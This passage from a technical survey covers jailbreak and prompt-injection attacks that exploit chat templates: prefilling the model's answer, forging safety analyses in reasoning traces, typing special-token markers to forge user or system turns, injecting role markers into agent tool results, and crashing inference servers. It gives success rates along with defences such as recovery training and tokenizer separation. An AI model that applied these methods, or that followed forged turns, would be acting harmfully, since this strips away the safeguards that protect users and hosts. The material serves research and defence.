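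Jiang and colleagues consider this a significant loss because it took Vicuna from about the level of Llama-2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to below that of the 7-billion one. The evidence for a fixed trade-off is weak, though. When they mixed harmless examples into the training, the MT-Bench score varied between 5.26 and 6.36 depending on the proportions and the number of passes. The highest score beat the original model's, but the ChatML attack still worked on that version of Vicuna 33.3% of the time. Shorter training on attacks alone almost stopped the deletion attack (2.6%) but also left ChatML at 33.3%. Training against one altered format doesn't reliably protect against another.

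Later work offers partial improvements. Leong and colleagues monitored the model's internal values while it wrote, without changing its weights. When the method detected harmful content, it pushed these values in the direction associated with harmful requests, which triggers a refusal. This cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama-3-8B. They describe the method as a proof of concept that leaves the underlying shortcut in place, and they tested it against jailbreaks in the user's message, not missing templates.

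Another approach puts part of the template back. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the assistant header's tokens carry a strong signal of harmfulness even when researchers insert them partway through an answer, and that the signal gets clearer as a harmful answer goes on. The pattern held for Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. A host could in principle insert these tokens to check an answer to a bare prompt, but someone who runs the model at home can leave the check out.

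Shen and colleagues suggest training models on many different templates from the start, which addresses the cause more directly than patching individual formats, but they did not test it. They also recommend that hosts stop callers from changing the template. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study that tested eight commercial models, similarly warns of risks in text-completion interfaces and calls for safeguards in how companies deploy their models. A host can stop this attack without retraining by wrapping every request in the template, as long as no other route to the model accepts a raw prompt.

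## Writing the opening of the model's answer

A host can wrap every request in the template and still let the caller write part of the model's answer. The bookshop's prompt stopped at the assistant header, and the model chose the first word after it. With a prefill, the caller supplies that word and perhaps many more, and the model continues from there. Programmers use this to control an answer's format. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, give the example of structured data, where starting the answer in the right format works more consistently than asking for it. (Engineers also use "prefilling" for the stage in which a model processes its input before it generates anything, which is a different matter.)

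An attacker uses the feature to skip the refusal. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write $P_M(\cdot \mid x)$ for the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to a request $x$. The attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of the answer, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, so the first token the model chooses is

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

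The attacker leaves the weights and the user's message unchanged. Nothing in the prompt records who wrote the tokens after the assistant header, so the attacker's words influence the rest of the answer just as the model's own would.

### Shallow safety training

A few words can be enough because safety training mostly changes how a model starts its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to two small chat models. Llama-2 opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. They then tested the corresponding base models, which had no safety training, with a refusal already written at the start of each answer. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time on its own and 2.1% of the time when the answer began with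 a short apology and refusal. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A developer could therefore get most of the visible benefit of safety training by training only the opening words of a model's answers.

To find out whether training had worked this way, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each request, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. They measured

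$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the two models' probabilities for token $k$, given the request and the harmful answer so far. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

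They explain the problem by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product to zero by making the first token impossible, even if the rest would be certain to follow it. A prefill supplies the first token, so only the second probability matters. Ordinary training does little to reduce that probability. People who write example answers don't start a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

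Prefilling Llama-2 with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate from almost zero to 42.1%. Prefilling 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%, so the first five had most of the effect. Attackers who only varied the sampling settings and tried again got harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests, presumably because the model sometimes began its answer differently than usual by chance.

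Li and colleagues tested whether the position of the words matters. Asking in the user's message for an answer that began with a phrase of agreement succeeded at most 1.2% of the time on any model. Placing irrelevant text in the answer itself succeeded up to 7.9% of the time. Placing the phrase of agreement there succeeded between 4.0% and 91.0% of the time, depending on the model.

### Early tests, including hosted models

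Jiang and colleagues, who also tested what happens without a template, call a prefill a message overflow attack because the user's text runs on past the assistant header. They tried three kinds on eight models, with the same 520 requests and the same moderator model as in their format tests:

| Model | No attack | One fixed phrase | Phrase that restates the request | Five phrases per request, written by an uncensored model |
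|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 95.2% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 83.8% | 53.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 84.2% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 24.2% | 11.0% | 48.1% |

On the four open-weight models, the fixed phrase was a more effective attack than deleting the template. It also worked on Gemini and Claude, whose APIs did not let callers change the template. Wrapping the request in a template is therefore not enough protection if the caller can still write in the assistant's turn. The best wording varied unpredictably between models. Restating the request raised the success rate about tenfold on Claude 2.1 but cut it by more than half on Claude 3.

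Li and colleagues used a second language model to search for the wording of the prefill. It takes the request, the last prefill and the resulting answer, and writes a new prefill, repeating this until a judge reports success or the attempts run out. They tested six hosted models. On DeepSeek V3, two Gemini 2.0 models and GPT-3.5, a fixed phrase succeeded between 36.5% and 91.0% of the time, and the search raised this to between 85.3% and 99.6%. The rates were much lower for Claude, at 12.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's answers often stopped after a few words, which Li and colleagues took as a possible sign of a separate output filter. When they combined the search with a jailbreak that rewrites the request and sets it inside a scenario, the rates rose to 85.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than with the rewriting alone, so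 any such filter often missed these answers.

### FAR.AI's study of open-weight models

Each of these studies covered at most eight models and only a few styles of prefill. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tested 23 styles on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Some prefills are just an agreement to help. Others imitate internal system messages, cite invented research on the subject, or present the answer as the continuation of a longer text. A few are reversed or filled with junk. For 20 of the styles, a version of Gemma 3 that does not refuse requests wrote five variants for each request, and a short program made prefills for the other three by altering plainer ones. The 179 requests, from a set called ClearHarm, are unambiguously harmful and mainly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

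Two judge models scored each answer without seeing the prefill. One rated how much the answer would help with the harmful activity, on a scale that Struppek and colleagues converted to run from 0 to 1, and the other said only whether the answer was harmful. An attempt counted as a success if the lower of the two scores, $h$, was at least 0.8. For request $r$, style $a$ and variant $v$, this is

$$S(r, a, v) = \mathbf{1}\left[h(r, a, v) \ge 0.8\right].$$

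They report two success rates over the set of requests $R$:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \max_{v} S(r, a, v), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \max_{a, v} S(r, a, v).$$

The first measure is the success rate of the most successful style, with five tries per request. The second counts an attack on a request as successful if any of the 115 prefills worked. Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill and divided the answers into 23 groups of five, so that the baseline had as many tries as the prefill attacks on both measures.

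Among the large recent models, the best single style succeeded 74% of the time on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. With all the styles available, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the exception, at 75%, and no single style exceeded about 32% on it.

Averaged over six large models, the styles differed widely:

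| Style of prefill | Average success, five tries per request |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a system message | 73.7% |
| Invented citation | 67.5% |
| Continuation of a longer text | 67.3% |
| Agreement that names the request | 47.1% |
| Generic agreement | 19.6% |

Scrambled prefills mostly did badly. Prefills that express generic agreement are similar to the fixed phrase that had succeeded on 84.2% of requests to Llama-3 two years earlier. The studies used different judges and requests, so the size of the fall in success rate is uncertain, but newer large models seem to recover better from a simple "yes". They have not learned to recover from openings that give a reason to continue.

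Smaller models have improved less. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested prefills that simply agree and name the request on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best version succeeded 23.1% of the time on Gemma, 77.1% on Llama-3.1 and almost every time on Qwen3. On Qwen3, ending the prefill with a colon and a line break raised the success rate from slightly over 60% to nearly 100%. Without an attack, Qwen3 was the least likely of the three to comply.

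Struppek and colleagues found no sign that larger models resist prefills better. Within most families, $\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ was about the same at every size, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, it was higher for larger ones. However, this measure is poorly suited to comparing sizes, because when at least one of 115 attempts succeeds on nearly every request for every model, a model that resists twice as often on each attempt gets almost the same score.

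### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before its final answer, with special tokens marking where the thinking starts and stops. An attacker can put a prefill in either part. In their main tests, Struppek and colleagues put it at the start of the thinking. The DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi models then typically wrote the harmful material in their thinking and often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the material was well organised, often as numbered steps or working code. This is fair for an attacker who runs the model at home and sees everything it writes, but the success rate would be lower on a service that shows callers only the final answer.

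GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, resisted this version. Even with every style available, prefills in the thinking of the 120-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 25% of requests. The model usually wrote a brief note that the request was not allowed and then refused. But when Struppek and colleagues inserted an empty thinking section and put the prefill in the final answer, success rose to at least 99% on both GPT-OSS models. The models had apparently learned to decide whether to refuse while thinking, and the empty section skipped that step. Deleting the chat template has a similar effect on older models.

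The same trick did little against the newest Qwen models, which mostly ignored the inserted end marker and started thinking anyway.

An attacker can also forge the model's safety decision. Struppek and colleagues noticed that GPT-OSS begins its thinking with a short safety analysis, so they wrote one in the same style that rated the request as safe. This succeeded 92.2% of the time. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, imitating the model's reasoning about harm succeeded 54.8% of the time, and 83.8% when they also cut the thinking short after the prefill. Both figures are well above the 32% that the best general style achieved. They did little trial and error on these prefills, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

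### How useful the answers are

A model that starts in an unnatural way might comply but answer badly. Struppek and colleagues checked this by adding prefills to ordinary test questions. With its thinking left empty, GPT-OSS-120B lost between 10 and 54 percentage points on a mathematics test where it normally scores 96.2%. The Qwen3-Next models, which kept their thinking, lost little or nothing on the same test except when the prefill scrambled the text. The forged safety analysis lowered GPT-OSS's scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 on a set of hard science questions. It also produced longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens against 1,754 for the general styles.

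FAR.AI later tested three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including a forged safety assessment. Struppek and colleagues likewise report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Someone with the weights can also edit them to remove refusals, which is called abliteration. Struppek and colleagues compared the best answers from edited models with the best ones obtained by prefilling, and used GPT-5.2 to judge which were clearer, more complete and more detailed. The prefilled answers won 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS, but the edited model's answers won 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. So a prefill that counts as a success can still produce a worse answer than the model is capable of.

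None of these tests shows that the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues didn't check the facts, although they expect most answers to be largely accurate because the models are generally accurate on harmless questions. The requests were also mainly for general information, so it is still unclear whether prefills work as well on demanding technical problems.

### What "any of many tries" measures

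$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ measures whether any of 115 prefills gets past the model, not how likely a given attempt is to work. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, $\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ is 75%, while the best style succeeds about 32% of the time.

Such a figure should be compared with the success rate without prefills. When Struppek and colleagues sent each request to DeepSeek-R1 115 times without a prefill, the model gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Prefills could therefore add at most 17 points for that model, and repeated asking explains most of its result. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused plain requests much more consistently, so most of the rise in their success rates must come from the prefills.

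The measure also assumes that the attacker can recognise a good answer. The judges pick out the one success in 115 tries, but a person without training in chemistry may not be able to tell a correct procedure from a plausible one. Each extra try also gives the judges another chance to make a mistake. If they wrongly passed 1% of useless answers, independently each time, there would be a 69% chance of at least one false success among 115 useless answers. The low baselines on the most resistant models suggest that such errors are rare for ordinary refusals. They may be more common for prefilled answers, which can sound helpful without containing much, although requiring both judges to agree should reduce them. Struppek and colleagues read some answers themselves and found a few errors in both directions.

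But the figure can also be lower than what attackers can achieve. The tailored attack on Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on more requests (83.8%) than all 23 general styles together.

A newer FAR.AI attack requires no search for each request. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Moonshot AI's open-weight model in November. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% with one short prefill, reused word for word. An attacker who has that text needs neither a collection of prefills nor any skill in writing them. The result also shows that a model's refusal of direct requests reveals little about what it does after a prefill.

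### Training models to recover

The obvious remedy is to train models on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama-2 to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they cut the harmful answer off at a random point within its first 100 tokens and trained the model to refuse from there. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers. For prefills of 5 to 40 tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 42.1–57.0% to 2.8–4.5%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Other attacks also became less effective. Changing the sampling settings, for example, worked on 11.3% of requests, down from 54.9%.

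Some models recover without this training. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw Gemma agree to a harmful request, announce the instructions, and then abruptly state that it could not provide them. They argue that developers should encourage this behavior even though the response is incoherent.

Qi and colleagues trained on openings taken from harmful answers, which may not cover other kinds of prefill, such as longer ones. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, models trained to recover refused only about 40% of the time after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens. Checking the model's internal values at inserted assistant-header tokens kept refusals near 100% regardless of the prefill's length, with almost no refusals of harmless requests. Very long prefills are a severe test, though, because an attacker who can write 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has part of what the model is supposed to withhold.

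Jiang and colleagues' adversarial training, which included prefills, reduced the fixed phrase's success rate on Vicuna from 89.4% to 23.1% after 5 passes and to 1.9% after 20. A system message reminding the model to behave responsibly reduced the rate only to 63.3%.

Defences designed for attacks in the user's message work unevenly against prefill attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such method cut the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. The rate was 5.5% or less on three of them, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%.

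Two other methods move the safety decision away from the first words. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to plan an answer and check it before replying. The researchers report that the model's safety score fell by only 3.68% on average when they followed several jailbreaks with text imitating the start of that check. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment and then a decision that controls the rest of the answer. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and not just in the first few tokens. But an attacker who can write the start of the answer may be able to write a whole assessment with a favourable decision, as in the forged-analysis attack on GPT-OSS. The *Reasoned Safety Alignment* test imitated only the start of a check, so it did not test this stronger attack.

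A host can also intervene while the model runs. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked two internal signals during a prefill, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. Both weakened, but by the end the harm signal was still detectable, while the refusal signal had dropped to its level for harmless requests. Their method records both signals before the prefill begins and restores the refusal signal when it fades. This substantially reduces the success of short and long prefills without retraining, but only where the host chooses to run it.

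An open-weight model's defence against prefilling has to be in its weights, which an attacker can edit. Even a model that recovered from every prefill would still be vulnerable to abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals. Abliteration had success rates of 78.2% to 98.3% on the three models FAR.AI compared. A company that hosts a model has a simpler defence because it can refuse any request that ends with an unfinished assistant message.

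## User text that imitates the template

The bookshop's customer can type anything into the message field, including the characters of an end-of-turn marker followed by a whole new turn. The template still adds its own markers around the message, but the model may receive a forged turn, meaning text from the customer that it treats as a message from another role. The tokenizer may convert the typed characters into real special tokens, so that the model receives exactly what a genuine turn would contain. Even if the tokenizer leaves them as ordinary text, the model may still treat them as a turn. A host can rule out the conversion with careful programming, but it can't guarantee how the model will react to ordinary text, because the model learned from examples how to tell who is speaking.

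### How typed text becomes a special token

A similar mistake makes databases vulnerable to SQL injection. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type characters that end the data early and add a command, which the database then runs. The usual fix is to send commands and data separately. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who argues that tokenizers allow the same attack when they recognize special tokens in user text.

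Willison's example is the marker that opens the assistant's turn in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. It consists of the word "assistant" between vertical bars and angle brackets. The same characters can reach the model in two forms:

| Special-token parsing | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| On (the default) | 32001 |
| Off | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

The number 32001 is reserved for the start of an assistant turn. The six other numbers stand for ordinary pieces of text, and 29989 appears twice because the marker has two vertical bars. A server can therefore insert 32001 itself when it applies the template and encode the user's text with parsing turned off.

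Hugging Face added an option for this to its library in August 2023. The library's function for applying chat templates usually doesn't handle typed markers correctly, although Willison thought it probably did and wanted confirmation. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 tokenizers from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, selecting those that had a chat template and met their other conditions. By default, all 256 converted a typed marker into the real token, and 99.6% also did so through the template function.

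With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still converted at least one marker. The share was 84.7% for Qwen's tokenizers and 72.2% for DeepSeek's, but zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The option covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares as special, and many developers don't declare the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which together serve 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models. The missing tool-result markers matter most, because tool results often contain text written by strangers.

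Serving software differs too in how it handles typed markers. Zhan and colleagues typed six markers into user messages and tool results on vLLM 0.11.0, and all six reached the model as real special tokens. The documentation of llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models on ordinary computers, lists protection against this attack as a feature of its template engine. A template normally produces a plain string, and llama.cpp's developers note that a typed marker in that string looks identical to a real one. Their engine therefore records where the text came from. Some hosted APIs reject any message that contains a marker.

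### Crashing the server

Typed markers can also break the software around the model. *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, shows what happens when a text message contains the marker for an image or a video but no file. vLLM counted one video, looked for its dimensions in an empty list and crashed. On TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software, one request corrupted the program's internal state and the next crashed the process on the graphics card. Ollama tried to use memory outside its permitted range. One server often handles hundreds of users, so a single message could interrupt service for all of them, although on some systems only the sender's request failed.

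Ding and colleagues also found the problem on cloud services, including Microsoft Azure, Google's Vertex AI, NVIDIA NIM, OpenRouter and SiliconFlow. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the vLLM project fixed it. Meta replied that users could deny service only to themselves, and the developers of MLX, another engine, did not consider it a vulnerability. The researchers received no response about Ollama, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM or Hugging Face's serving software.

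They then built a program to look for ways to read or alter other users' conversations. It found none, but it could only test the systems from outside. They estimated that about 0% of open models use Hugging Face's protective option, and they reported in their slides that serving software fails to start with the option on.

### Forged turns in a chatbot's text box

In early attacks with typed markers, users tried to prefill the model's answer through a text box. They typed a harmful request, a forged assistant header and the first words of a helpful answer for the model to continue. Server-side wrapping interferes with this because the template adds its own assistant header after the user's text, where the answer would have continued. The model then often refuses.

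Zhu and colleagues measured this on four open-weight models run locally, using 440 requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. Plain requests succeeded 28.0% of the time on average. The typed version of Jiang and colleagues' prefill attack succeeded 29.0% of the time, so wrapping removed nearly all of its effect. Virtual Context, another attack with forged markers, succeeded 34.7% of the time.

MetaBreak, the paper's own attack, averaged 62.0%, ranging from 45.2% on Qwen-2.5 to 87.3% on Llama-3.3. It makes the template's extra header look like part of a pattern the model has just seen, so the header no longer interrupts the forged answer. Two attacks without special tokens did about as well on average. GPTFuzzer reached 61.6%, and PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively, reached 56.8%. Combining MetaBreak with either one raised the average to over 81%, so the methods probably exploit partly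 different weaknesses.

MetaBreak had a clearer advantage when a moderator model screened each message first. With a further step to disguise telltale words, it beat PAP by 11.6 percentage points and GPTFuzzer by 34.8, averaged over three moderators. Most of the lead over PAP came from Google's ShieldGemma, where it was 24.5 points, compared with 3.7 for Llama Guard. The moderators didn't check the answers, so these figures don't apply to a host that also screens output.

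Zhu and colleagues then attacked seven online services:

| Model | How they reached it | MetaBreak | PAP | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | Chatbot | 94.1% | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Chatbot | 50.7% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Chatbot | 47.5% | 39.3% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4 | Chatbot | 39.8% | 43.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Chatbot | 71.8% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | API | 55.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% |
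| Claude Opus 4 | API | 59.1% | 38.4% | 22.0% |
| Average | | 59.8% | 51.6% | 43.5% |

The chatbots were on Poe and HuggingChat, and a simple test on each platform suggested that neither removed typed special tokens. The online and laboratory averages are close, but Phi-4 fell from 69.8% to 39.8%.

Zhu and colleagues attacked the last two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, by sending separate messages with role labels through the API. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their special tokens, so an attacker can't type them, and Zhu and colleagues state that MetaBreak does not work on chatbots backed by proprietary models. The results for these two models therefore measure what an attacker can do with control of the whole message list, not with only the text box in ChatGPT or Claude.

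The requests in SORRY-Bench also vary in seriousness. Many people would consider some of them harmless, such as drafting a lease, and MetaBreak did especially well on legal advice and false advertising. When the researchers checked 50 MetaBreak answers by hand, they found that 16% of those the judge had labeled successes were failures and 20% of those it had labeled failures were successes.

*Dialogue Injection Attack*, which forges whole exchanges between the user and the assistant, reports success on 89% of AdvBench requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for GPT-4o, with up to ten queries per request. GPT-4o's template is secret, but API customers can write earlier assistant messages directly, so its figure is also weak evidence about what someone could achieve by typing into a text box. With one query, the results depended heavily on the model and the version of the attack. A version that asks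 the model to continue a forged answer succeeded 90.6% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and never on Llama-3.1-8B. A version that delays the harmful part of the answer succeeded 28.7% of the time on Gemma and 65.4% on Llama.

An attacker who types forged turns needs to know the template, but may be able to work it out. In tests with three models, researchers could tell which of two published templates a model used with roughly 90% accuracy or better, within ten queries. Switching templates to confuse attackers can make a model less helpful. When the researchers retrained Gemma-2-2B to use Llama 3's template, its score on a general helpfulness test fell from 41.2 to 28.8.

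Shen and colleagues tested imitation on commercial models whose real templates they could not change. They pasted into prompts, as text, altered templates that their search had found for open models from the same families. The success rate averaged 90% across five models, counting a request as a success if any of the five best templates worked. The best single template averaged 63%, ranging from 40% on Qwen-Plus to 100% on DeepSeek-Reasoner. Shen and colleagues used 100 requests and call the study preliminary. They did not test the same words without the markers, and the altered templates can change more than the format, so imitating the structure may account for only part of the effect.

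### Forged turns in tool output

Forged turns matter even more for agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. An attacker who writes a web page or an email controls only part of a tool result, and tool results rank below the user's messages. A forged turn can get around that ranking by making the attacker's text look like a message from the user or the system.

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) wrapped malicious instructions in the target model's own role markers. They tested six open-weight models on two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents carry out simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel, while InjecAgent checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned result. On AgentDojo, plain instructions succeeded 5.18% of the time on average, while the same instructions inside role markers succeeded 32.05% of the time. On InjecAgent, the markers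 roughly tripled the average success rate, from 15.13% to 45.90%, and it reached 52.33% when a forged conversation led up to the malicious instruction.

The effect varied widely across models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain instruction but followed the forged version 57.3% of the time. Grok-2's rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute the small increase to a template without strong role markers.

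The attack also worked on closed models, although the researchers didn't know their templates. On InjecAgent, Qwen3's markers raised the average success rate against GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4.4% to 29.6%. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can wrap the instruction in several templates at once. Filters that delete exact markers are easy to evade. After random changes to a tenth of the template's characters, the attack still succeeded more often than plain text on the three models tested.

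Automated search has produced higher figures. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports an average of 79.76% on AgentDojo across seven agents built on closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. The models and set-ups differ from those in *ChatInject*, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of the search.

### What the real tokens add

A forged marker could work because it reaches the model as a special token or because it looks like one. Zhan and colleagues separated the two by sending the same characters to the same model in both forms. Encoding a marker as ordinary text also makes the prompt longer, so they added a control that keeps the special tokens and splits some ordinary words into smaller pieces until the lengths match. The contribution of the special tokens is then

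$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{split}),$$

where "matched" is the control and "split" is the version with markers as ordinary text. The forged turns were inside tool results. These are the success rates when the attacker wanted the agent to take a harmful action:

| Model | Markers as special tokens | Same markers as ordinary text | Role labels in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
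| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

The control stayed within 1.7 points of the version with special tokens, so the extra length hardly mattered. In this test, $\Delta$ was about 60 points on three of the models but only 8.1 on Qwen3-8B, because that model could infer a new turn from the text alone. It seems to need its reasoning for this, since the ordinary-text version fell from 75.3% to 35.8% with reasoning switched off.

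Zhan and colleagues suggest that special tokens gain their influence in training, where they appear only at real boundaries between messages. In all three pairs of models they compared, the instruction-tuned version favoured the special tokens more than its base model did.

A host that encodes markers as ordinary text therefore blocks much of this attack until the attacker adapts. The researchers tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings for each model and got back to 92.2% on Llama-3.1, 70.4% on GLM-4.5 and 72.6% on Seed-OSS. The best spelling for each of these models used ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to those of the special tokens. MetaBreak uses the same idea. Filtering out special tokens cut its average success rate to 26.4%, slightly below that of plain requests, but substituting nearby ordinary tokens restored it to about its original level. Finding these substitutes requires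 the model's embedding table, which is public only for open-weight models.

### A guarantee about tokens

Yang and colleagues designed an encoder that no spelling can defeat, in the narrow sense that no typed text ever becomes a special token. Let $C$ be the set of tokens reserved for the template and $E$ the function that encodes message content. The host wants

$$E(t) \cap C = \varnothing \quad \text{for every text } t.$$

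Standard tokenizers can turn marker strings in a user's message into reserved tokens because the same function encodes both the template and the messages. The researchers' version uses a separate function for each. The message encoder has no table linking marker strings to reserved tokens, and the template inserts those tokens by number. The system therefore doesn't have to search messages for suspicious text, and every character of a message reaches the model.

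The new encoder has an advantage over filters that delete markers, because some people have good reasons to write them. For example, a programmer might ask a chatbot to correct a template. When asked about text that contained markers, models answered 59.9% of questions correctly with the new encoder, 8.5% with standard tokenization and 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers.

The guarantee did little against forged turns in the simplest test. Yang and colleagues gave five models material to classify or answer questions about, and hid in it an instruction to output a certain string. The instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time without markers, 99.9% with a forged user turn made of special tokens, and 92.8% when the new encoder turned those markers into ordinary text. With misspelled markers, it succeeded 93.0% of the time. For a forged system turn, the encoder raised the success rate from 46.9%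 to 68.0%.

The result changed when the system message told the models to treat the user's text as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this sentence cut the plain instruction's success rate to 4.1%, but a forged turn with special tokens still succeeded 98.3% of the time. The encoder lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%. On Ministral-3-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.0%, 99.0% and 23.3%. The encoder thus helps most when the model would ignore the attacker's instruction without the forged turn, but it added nothing for models already trained to ignore instructions in a data field. The large effects that Zhan and colleagues measured in tool results fit this pattern, since models also learn to give less weight to instructions there.

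### How models judge who is speaking

A model can correctly identify the speaker by finding the latest special token that starts a turn and reading the role word after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a two-layer network could follow this rule. But ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn it, because in normal conversations the special tokens, formatting and writing style all indicate the same speaker. A model that relies on style, or on anything that resembles a marker, makes almost no mistakes until an attacker makes these cues disagree.

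Edelman and colleagues tested which cues models use by asking them who had sent a piece of text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by misleading content but was often fooled by fake markers around random text. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content than by markers.

Attacks that combined both cues worked on every model they tested. On office tasks from AgentDojo, they compared how often a model followed a malicious instruction from the real user with how often it followed the same instruction from a forged user inside a tool result:

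| Model | From the real user | From a forged user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Three of the four models treated the forged user almost exactly like the real one. Their refusals seem to depend on the content of the instruction rather than on whether the user really sent it. In a second test, where the attacker's tasks were as harmless as the user's, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). Both tests let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, so an application that filters tool output might be harder to attack.

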